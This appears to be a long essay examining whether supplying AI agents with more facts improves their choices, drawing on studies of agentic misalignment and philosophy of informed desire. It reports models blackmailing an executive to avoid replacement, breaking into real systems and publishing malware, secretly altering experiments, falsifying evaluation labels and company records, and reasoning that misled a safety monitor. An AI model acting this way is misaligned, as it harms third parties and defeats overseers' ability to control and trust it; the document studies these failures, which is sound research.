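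One reason for caution is that the experiment used only one model. A stronger agent would probably read all eight messages without help, so the difficulty of finding facts would protect people less. The note is also a poor test of information because, besides telling the model which action would work, it described the harmful action as the outcome of an assessment that someone had already made. The model could have taken this as approval, which may have contributed as much as the fact itself to the rise from 25.4% to 45.3%.

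Another language model sorted the runs into the three categories. One of the researchers checked 30 of them and agreed with the model's classification in 25, but in only 6 of the 10 from the version with open messages and no note. In three of the disagreements, the model had counted a polite request as a threat, so the 25.4% may be too high. Also, not every "harmful" choice is a sign of flawed values. In one of the full set of conflicts, an agent can save a hundred lives by delaying someone's non-urgent help by ten minutes, and most people would want it to do so.

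### When more context led to refusal

The same study also contains evidence in favour of supplying more information. Jaipersaud and Creager asked the model to choose between harm and refusal by answering with a single letter. They put each conflict to it first in a few lines, and then at the end of a fictional scenario that explained the circumstances. They measured its preference as *d*, the logarithm of the odds that it would choose harm. The results roughly followed a line:

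```
d with the scenario  =  −7.53 + 1.10 · (d without it)
```

If the model was evenly split without the scenario (*d* = 0), the line gives *d* = −7.53 with the scenario, or about a 0.05% chance of choosing harm. In the conflict about the confidential AI model, the average probability of choosing harm fell from 0.84 to below 0.001.

Better information may account for some of this shift, because the scenario included the fact that no outsider had permission to receive the files. But it also included the reason sending them would work, and it turned an abstract question into a story, so the experiment can't isolate what made the model more cautious.

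The caution also depended on how the model had to answer. Given the same scenarios, it chose harm with an average probability of 0.375 when it answered with a letter, in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue a command to a software tool. In the conflict about the confidential files, it almost never chose harm when it answered with a letter, but it chose to send the files in all ten sentences and all ten commands.

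Attention might explain the difference. The question with two letters described the recipient as unauthorised right beside the options, while the other formats mentioned this only in the scenario. If so, the model had the fact but didn't use it, and a reminder beside each proposed action might help. The mailbox experiment gives reason to doubt that, because its note also described the harm plainly, yet harmful actions became more common.

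In another test, Jaipersaud and Creager wrote the letter into the transcript themselves and then asked the model to act. The model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 trials when the letter stood for harm, but in only 71 of 2,520 when it stood for refusal, although the facts of each conflict were the same. A scaffold that keeps a model's earlier decisions in the prompt may therefore make the model stick to a bad choice, even if the scaffold later supplies good information.

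They also examined what the model was trading off. They had it compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another, and from these comparisons they calculated an importance score *G* for each goal and a severity score *H* for each harm. A simple sum predicted its choices in the short prompts:

```
d ≈ α + β_G · G − β_H · H
```

The constants α, β_G and β_H come from fitting the formula to some of the conflicts. On conflicts left out of the fitting, the sum explained 55.8% of the variation in *d*, compared with 23.4% for goals alone and 30.2% for harms alone. The model seems to weigh the goal against the harm, as the decision rule would suggest. If so, the effect of a fact depends on which side of the sum it changes. Evidence that the harm is worse than the model thought should make it more likely to refuse, while evidence that more depends on the goal should make it more willing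 to do harm. Both could be true, and an office mailbox probably contains many messages about why a deadline matters.

### Models that recognised the harm

Earlier experiments had shown that a model may recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action to protect its goal or its own operation. Each model played an agent that read email at a fictional company, with the goal of serving American interests. It learned that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

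The models often wrote that what they were about to do was wrong. Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical" but reasoned that the threat and the lack of time might make it the most effective option. In a related scenario in which an agent could leak military blueprints to a competitor, DeepSeek-R1 listed the breach of confidentiality as a risk but judged that national security outweighed it. The models seem to have known these facts but given them too little weight. It is hard to see what a scaffold could have told them about the harm that they hadn't already written down, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its action.

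Anthropic also ran versions with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals. The models still had access to sensitive personal information, but none blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything, in a single run. As in the earlier example of an agent that needed to know which manager to threaten, the private information became dangerous once the agent had a use for it.

Explicit prohibitions reduced harmful behavior, but not enough. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to endanger people, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information outside the company, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its rate of leaking documents fell from 96% to 75%. The rules contained little information about the harm, so they probably worked as instructions, through the penalty *c* described earlier, which outweighed the goal in some runs but not in others.

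The assigned goal also had a large effect on whether the model leaked documents. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with each of eight goals in a version of the leak scenario without a threat of replacement. The model leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, but in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

These rates don't predict how often agents would do such things at work, because Anthropic blocked the harmless alternatives and revised the scenarios until certain Claude models misbehaved. It also placed the important clues close together, which might have led models to assume they should use the clues. A retrieval step could have a similar effect by putting the most relevant passages from a large mailbox side by side.

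The models may also have suspected a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being evaluated. Anthropic knew of no real cases of agentic misalignment at the time, but it has since disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

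### What has improved since 2025

Later Claude models did much better on these tests, mainly because Anthropic changed how it trained them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 took none of the harmful actions in Anthropic's current set of agentic misalignment tests. It attributes the earlier failures largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without tools.

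In one experiment, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down an opportunity to do harm. This lowered the average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas of their own, worked just as well.

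Kutasov and colleagues also give examples of the models' reasoning in the blackmail scenario. By default, models that chose blackmail often acknowledged that it was ethically doubtful and then put the goal first. A model trained on the advice conversations considered the same plan, rejected it as manipulative and accepted being replaced. Both kinds of model had the same information about Kyle from the mailbox, but the trained model gave more weight to the harm to him, a change that a scaffold could not have made.

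But some of the earlier misbehaviour may not have come from stable values. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected a fictional AI to act. A scaffold designer could change the name without retraining the model. This might improve the model's conduct without giving it any new information about the people affected.

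Good results on the blackmail tests haven't ruled out similar problems elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures in models from several developers. In 11 of 20 runs of a simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment it objected to. In the example described in detail, the model had learned from the team's messages that its objections had failed, and it reasoned that open resistance would fail too.

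One controlled experiment varied only the information Claude Mythos Preview had about the consequences of its answer. The model had to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other AI had refused for ethical reasons, for example because the work would support mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that developers would use transcripts with that label to discourage such refusals in future models, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. The rate was 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no such use, and 16.7% when it stated that developers would use transcripts labelled "compliant" this way instead.

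Consequence simulation is meant to provide this kind of information. Here it gave the model a reason to falsify a record, although for a goal many people would share. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so the lower rates they found for other developers' models don't show that those models are more honest in general.

Two changes reduced the false labels. A stricter definition of compliance lowered Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model stopped giving usable labels. Keeping the original definition but adding an explicit option to decline lowered the rate to 4.4%. In both cases, the model still had information about how developers would use its answer.

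## When a model discounts the facts it is given

A model may read a true fact and discount it. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, despite plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's assessment, published that September, draws on both the models' own explanations and resampling, in which the researchers reran the models on edited transcripts.

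### Real systems in a supposed simulation

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. No prompt listed the systems the model could attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published malware on the real internet and used leaked credentials to enter a company's database. An internal research model of similar ability broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried eight times to give up the task but had no working command to do so.

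In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what they wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, where the models read evidence in ways that justified their actions, and partly to recklessness, where they pursued their tasks even when this could do harm. In the decision rule given earlier, biased reasoning distorts the probabilities, while recklessness looks like giving harm too little weight, a problem the information reply does not cover.

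### Evidence that changed the reasoning but not the actions

Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address whether the other 27% were real. When security companies' scanners installed its software, for example, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

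The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias. The copies had to say whether each output was real, while the acting model could ignore the question. The acting model had also read that it had no internet access, which was a good reason to start with a low probability, but repeated evidence should have outweighed it. If the model started at 1% and each output was only twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulation, ten independent outputs would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 91%. Outputs from one network aren't fully independent, since a good enough imitation would get them all right. However, Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests to check whether the network was an imitation.

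Anthropic then tested whether stronger evidence that the target was real would change what the model did. It returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added details such as genuine security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of these reruns, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45%. In one rerun, the model wrote that it seemed to have found the real site "or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

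A model can write that a target might be real without expecting to hurt anyone, though Mythos 5 could also have known it was doing harm and not cared. At the end of reruns from this point and an earlier one, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged this possibility in 17% of cases with the added evidence and 10% without it, with overlapping margins of error. The evidence seems mostly to have made Mythos 5 mention a possibility that it then dismissed.

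When Anthropic added a blunter line to the preceding output, saying that the server was a live host on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every rerun. In 22% of the reruns, though, it looked for a simulated way to upload the software. The added line would have made no difference unless the model gave some weight to real harm or to a rule against causing it.

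That result supports the information reply, but someone has to know the fact before a scaffold can supply it. The people who ran these tests thought the models had no internet access, so the prompt gave the models false information about what they most needed to know.

### Which fact each model needed

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real. When Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked, the model said in 89% of answers that the company was real. In 75% it also said that it had authorization, usually reasoning that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Anthropic edited the transcript in three ways and measured how often the model still engaged with the company's website.

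| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass its login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice from the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The record about the business changed little because the model already believed its contents. The site's notice corrected the belief the attack depended on. The notice is good evidence for the information reply because it came from the company under attack and described what that company allowed. The last row is weaker evidence because a prohibition from the user is also an instruction.

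Opus 4.7 may not have needed a new fact. Its reasoning considered ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. The model had an unused fact, and a scaffold could have prompted the model to use it by asking the same questions before each new target.

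The research model worked harder to find out where it was, using about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real. It concluded that it had reached a complete replica. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, while the acting model judged only 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

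In the original run, the research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. But when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, and in none when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped in every rerun. It stopped in 14% of reruns with a neutral opening, and in none with a statement that the internet was simulated.

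The research model's values were therefore good enough to make it stop once it accepted that the company was real. But the opening stated that conclusion instead of giving evidence for it, and so skipped the step where the model had been going wrong. In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the deliberation with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model interpreted the evidence correctly and never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

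Telling the model about its options also helped. Anthropic added instructions saying that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In reruns from the point where its target shut down, the model always gave up within four turns. In reruns from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The promise of no penalty may have mattered as much as learning that it could quit, so this isn't purely a test of information, but it does show that a scaffold can reduce the pressure to explain facts away.

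### Flawed values, biased reading or momentum

As noted earlier, the same action can come from different combinations of probabilities and values. Suppose that completing a task is worth 1 to an agent, that the action does a harm of *h* if the target is real, and that the agent gives harm a weight *w*. If *r* is the probability it assigns to the target being real, it goes ahead when:

```
r · w · h  <  1
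```

Because *r* and *w* appear only as a product, halving either has the same effect. Suppose Priya's assistant gives full weight to the harm of 4 to Tom but suspects that the whole office is a test. If it puts the chance that Tom is real at 0.2, it sends the candid message, just as an assistant would if it were certain Tom was real but gave the harm to him a weight of 0.2.

Mythos 5's answers show how changing an estimate can have the same effect as changing a value. Anthropic asked it for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% without any new evidence. An agent with *w* = 1 goes ahead at 5% unless the harm is more than 20 times the benefit, and at 1% that threshold rises to 100 times. Across all the cases in which Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real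 harm, the same challenge led it to withdraw the admission 56% of the time and to stop or limit its actions 7% of the time.

The task seems to motivate such a shift. If so, the bias resembles the hopeful predictions described earlier, in which a model predicts the outcome its goal requires. It also threatens the separation that the information reply depends on. A scaffold that adds evidence to *I* may not improve *P* if the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

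The model's statements may have depended on more than the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 wrote that the environment was simulated, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text also found a signal that it was real. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

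Habit is a more innocent source of bias. Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, so it has usually been right to conclude that it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of its episodes of reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful attempts), Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake, and the website was fake. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause of the bias but found that further training could reduce it. A version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks that taught it to respect limits, including tasks where the right response was to accept failure, averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

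Biased reading doesn't fully excuse Mythos 5. The benefit of solving a made-up exercise is very small compared with the harm of attacking strangers. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, an agent with *w* = 1 should stop whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%. Mythos 5 estimated 1–5%, so it seems to have given harm too little weight even if those estimates were sincere. It stopped only when it was nearly certain, which also fits a small weight. The research model and Opus 4.7 seem less indifferent to harm, because the research model stopped to test its surroundings and Opus 4.7 mostly believed it had permission.

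An agent may also continue a course of action because it has already been following it. Anthropic inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. It never stopped without a reminder. The message and the model's weights were the same each time, so neither missing information nor a difference in weights can explain the decline. The other two models showed the same pattern.

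Momentum may also have affected what Mythos 5 believed. Shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers. About 180 actions later, the rate had dropped to around 15%, and it was near zero when the model published its malicious software. The rate rose again to about 40% after the scaffold condensed the long transcript for the second time, but it had fallen to nearly zero after the first, so condensing the transcript doesn't reliably reverse the decline.

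A scaffold designer could repeat the important fact immediately before each action. It is unknown, though, whether a plain statement of fact would lose its effect as quickly as the reminder did, because the reminder was an instruction about scope and Anthropic placed the line about the live server right before the model's next turn.

Biased reasoning can also mislead a second model. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor that used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for dangerous behaviour. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it accepted that the activity was permitted and flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A scaffold that passes a model's explanation to a reviewer along with the evidence may therefore make the review worse.

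### Newer models on the same transcripts and in a replica

Anthropic gave the same transcripts to newer models, so the model changed while the facts stayed fixed. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn about 23% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined every time, and Claude Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time. The improvement was uneven. At the corresponding point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never backed away, while Mythos 5.1 did so about 75% of the time. A model may also find it easier to abandon a plan that another model wrote.

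Anthropic therefore built a simulated replica of the exercise, in which each model acted from the start and the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic then counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system, deceiving a person or planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

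In every harmful run, the model had first written that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm. Their training seems to have improved both how they interpreted evidence and what they were willing to do based on it.

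But this time the models were right, because the replica was a simulation. The test can't show whether they would have held back if the same clues had come from the real world, and recognising a test may have improved their conduct. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic reports how often its models' awareness of being tested influences their choices, but says little about the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic's investigators found such an influence in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2.

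In a separate incident in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

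Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), they reported that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A low estimate of *r* can't easily explain those attacks. The model may have thought about the harm only when someone asked, in which case a reminder might help, or it may have given the harm too little weight. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

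METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate METR assessment based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it can't confirm or challenge the resampling results.

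### Measuring the gap between belief and action

Anthropic's experiments changed the evidence but couldn't measure a model's probabilities and values separately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure them separately in a much simpler setting. Their agent, a small open model called gpt-oss-20b, had to move through a maze drawn in text, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole maze at every step, so the agent was never missing a fact.

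Okcu and colleagues estimated what the model believed about its position, the key and the door by training simple classifiers on its internal activity. They estimated how much it valued each situation, written *g*, by fitting values to its choices. They then split the value it lost by choosing a poor action into two parts:

```
R = max over a of E[g(after a)]  −  E[g(after the chosen action)]
I = E[max over a of g(after a)]  −  max over a of E[g(after a)]
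total loss = R + I
```

E is an average over the situations the model might believe it is in. *I*, which here does not mean the agent's information, is what the model would gain by learning its exact situation before choosing. It corresponds to the difference between the two lines in Good's theorem. *R* is the belief-action gap, the loss from not choosing the best action given what the model already believes. Supplying facts about the maze can reduce *I*, but even a model with no uncertainty would incur a loss if it failed to act on what it knew.

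When the model had to answer without reasoning, *R* made up 0.467 of the total loss of 0.681, or about 69%. After reasoning, *R* made up 0.268 of 0.582, or about 46%. Reasoning brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs, even though the classifiers' estimates of those beliefs became less precise.

These percentages are rough, because the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Random guessing would get 25% right. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from error in the fitted values.

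Direct questions provide simpler evidence. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning to see which move it preferred, and asked six questions about its situation. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct, so the model showed no sign of having lost track of those facts.

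The written reasoning had much more influence. Okcu and colleagues combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen in that maze. The research model behaved similarly when Anthropic wrote the opening of its reasoning. Both models followed a conclusion in their reasoning more readily than the facts in their prompts.

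Timing also mattered. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When that choice differed from the model's original final move, the model switched every time if it had given the final move a probability below 0.7, but only 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 0.95. A scaffold may therefore work better if it supplies a fact before the model has settled on an action. The study can't show how much better, because the inserted sentence named a move instead of stating a fact, and moves in the maze couldn't harm anyone.

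### A fraud in the files

An office agent is closer to how scaffolds are ordinarily used. Lynch and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 access to the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company. Marcus asked it to tell investors that $180,000 remained to be shared out, and it sent notices to all eleven investors. It then opened a folder showing that the accounts held about $217,000 and that a $35,000 "consulting fee" was going to Marcus. The folder also contained a note from the company's lawyer telling him not to send any notice until she had approved the figure.

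When an investor asked why the amount was so low, GPT-5.5 drafted a reply that blamed ordinary closing costs and left out the payment. Marcus then said that the line recording the payment was left over from a planning exercise and asked for a tidier file. GPT-5.5 replaced the line with a generic reserve. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the fee.

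A missing fact may explain the notices, but not the reply or the altered file. GPT-5.5 had read about the payment, the lawyer's instruction and the investor's question. It could also recognise the problem, because in another run of the same scenario it refused to send the notice, saying that $180,000 would materially understate what investors were due. In the run where it helped, it never wrote that it was concealing fraud. It may have believed Marcus's explanation, much as Mythos 5 accepted that real systems were simulated, or suspected him but given more weight to finishing the job. The 2025 blackmail tests were easier to interpret because the models often wrote that they knew the action was wrong.

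A scaffold could place the lawyer's note and the bank balances beside each of Marcus's requests. That would make his explanation harder to accept but might not produce the right response. In another run, GPT-5.5 found a note with instructions not to mention the $217,000 figure to investors. The model passed information from Marcus's files to the lawyer and later warned investors from his laptop, although he had told it to stop taking actions. Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure too, because an agent that is wrong about its user could do serious damage, and refusing further help would have been safer.

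GPT-5.5 falsified company records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly against two other models, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But all four models could search the same laptop, and access to the evidence was not enough to make all of them act on it.

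## Whether learning a fact can change what an agent values

The decision rule used so far lets facts change an agent's probabilities but not its values. Some philosophers think that a person who properly takes in a fact may come to want different things. If the same were true of language models, a scaffold could repair flawed values by supplying facts, and the information reply would be wrong to claim that the scaffold leaves values unchanged.

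### Desires that rest on facts

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning can show that one thing causes another, but if we are indifferent to both, knowing the connection gives us no motive. He accepted the extreme consequence that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger makes no error of reasoning.

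Hume still gives facts a lot of influence over what people want. He might want a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but he writes that "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Philosophers distinguish final desires, for things people want for their own sake, from derived desires, for things people want because of what those things bring. The desire for the fruit is derived from a desire for a pleasant taste. In the decision rule, final desires are the numbers in U, and derived desires correspond to the totals the agent calculates for its actions.

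Suppose Priya's assistant wants to mention Tom's hospital appointment because it expects the invitees to resist moving the review without a serious reason. It then reads their calendars and finds that everyone is free on Friday and several had asked for that day. It no longer wants to mention the appointment, although its final desire, to move the meeting smoothly, hasn't changed. Someone who saw only its first draft might have concluded that it didn't care about Tom's privacy. If the assistant had wanted to spread news about Tom as an end in itself, it would still have wanted to after reading the calendars.

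Hume also explains why facts can seem to move people by themselves. Some desires, such as kindness to children, cause so little inner disturbance that people mistake them for reasoning. On this view, an assistant that protects Tom as soon as it learns about the client already had the concern and has only learned where it applies. This fits the information reply, including its limit, because a fact can't guide a concern that the assistant doesn't have.

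### What a fully informed person would want

Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Philosophers who think a person's good depends on what they want need to explain why the marriage would not be good for her. A common answer is that her good depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts.

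Richard Brandt turned this idea into a test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly confronts a desire with the relevant information, at moments when it could make a difference. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him as saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that this process would weaken it. The book's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* imagines a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 they will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but for whom 60 is too far away to worry about. Rehearsing what they already know might still extinguish their desire to start smoking. Similarly, a scaffold might improve a choice by putting a predicted harm beside each proposed action.

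Brandt's test doesn't favour kindness, though, because a cruel desire that survives the process counts as rational. Brandt thought that people who had gone through it would choose to live in a society with a utilitarian moral code, one designed to produce the most welfare overall. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper objects that this choice would come mainly from people who were already benevolent. Reflection can also strengthen a desire. For example, someone who traces a wish for wealth to childhood poverty may become prouder of that wish.

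Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person. In the formula given by Shemmer (2011) in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, considering my situation, would want me to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. After several trips on which clear drinks make him feel better, the actual Lonnie begins to like them for their own sake.

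Here experience has turned a derived desire into a final one, so Lonnie is a counterexample to the idea that learning never changes what people ultimately want. But the change took repeated rewards, which makes it more like training a model than adding a fact to its prompt. A scaffold that keeps the model's parameters fixed can't change the model this way. At most, it could keep a record of past results in the prompt, and the model might then act as though it had learned from them.

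Railton's account also concerns what is good for Lonnie, who has every reason to care about his own health. Railton bases moral rightness on what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and also counted the interests of everyone affected equally. An assistant that gives Tom's exposure a weight of 0.1 doesn't count interests equally, however full and vivid its information is.

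### Problems with the ideal advisor

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. To compare the lives open to a person, the informed self would have to know what each is like to live, and some experiences reveal things that nobody can learn from a description. Living all the lives in turn wouldn't solve the problem. An informed self that remembered the earlier lives wouldn't experience the later ones as an ordinary person would, and one that forgot each life before starting the next would end up with judgements from different standpoints, which may conflict. The blogger gwern replies in *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's argument, that these difficulties defeat the approach only if the informed self must never make a mistake. An advisor that is much better informed than the person could still be useful, and a scaffold could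 hardly be more than that.

Connie Rosati's objection is more damaging to the hope that information will improve values. Norlin (1995), reviewing her work, explains that a person may not care what their informed self wants. For example, if someone bluntly points out friends' faults, their informed self needs empathy to understand fully how this hurts the friends. If the actual person has no empathy, the empathetic self's advice may leave them unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves it would want them to.

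Norlin answers that whether people would care about such advice is an empirical question, and that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require all the facts, not to those that require only what the person can know. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. A blunt person who wants to be a better friend would then have a reason to listen. This reply relies on a motive the person already has. Shemmer adds that what the informed self can reasonably want for someone is limited by what it can reliably convey to them. A scaffold faces a similar limit, because it can convey only what fits in a prompt and what the model can use.

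Well-informed, coherent agents may still want different things. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that they would eventually want the same things, but in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) he concedes that the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises and find satisfying grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires, while Shcanlon's are based on a kind of social contract. Neither lacks a fact about how to achieve their ends, and Smith found no way to show that either reasons badly without assuming which desires are correct. He now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. Even if that argument succeeds, it would describe an ideal agent, and Smith allows that real agents can fall well short of that.

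Smith keeps a more modest idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams, that people are open to criticism if they lack a desire they would have after vividly imagining a situation. This may be the best philosophical case for detailed simulation. A model that reads only "Tom's privacy: reduced" might send the candid message, but withhold it after reading how Tom learns that the client knows. If the second description contains no new fact, the model is in effect giving the harm more weight, at least while the description is in the prompt. Smith interprets Williams's idea as a demand for coherence between what pleases someone in imagination and what they are disposed to bring about. On that reading, the description would draw on a response the model already has. A vivid description of what Priya stands to gain could push the model toward sending the message.

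### Seeing a situation rightly

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, rejects the division of motives into facts and desires. Suppose you are about to leave for a pleasant party when you learn that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. A follower of Hume would say you stay with the friend because you know this and care about your friends. McDowell thinks this explanation is incomplete because it leaves out why that concern prevailed over the other things you care about. A kind person sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters. The party then gives them no reason to leave that would need to be outweighed, and McDowell says such reasons have been silenced.

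On this view, anyone who sees the situation as a kind person does is already moved to act. Someone who knows that the friend is in trouble but goes to the party anyway doesn't fully see it that way, because the desire to go has clouded their appreciation of the situation. McDowell takes this idea from Aristotle.

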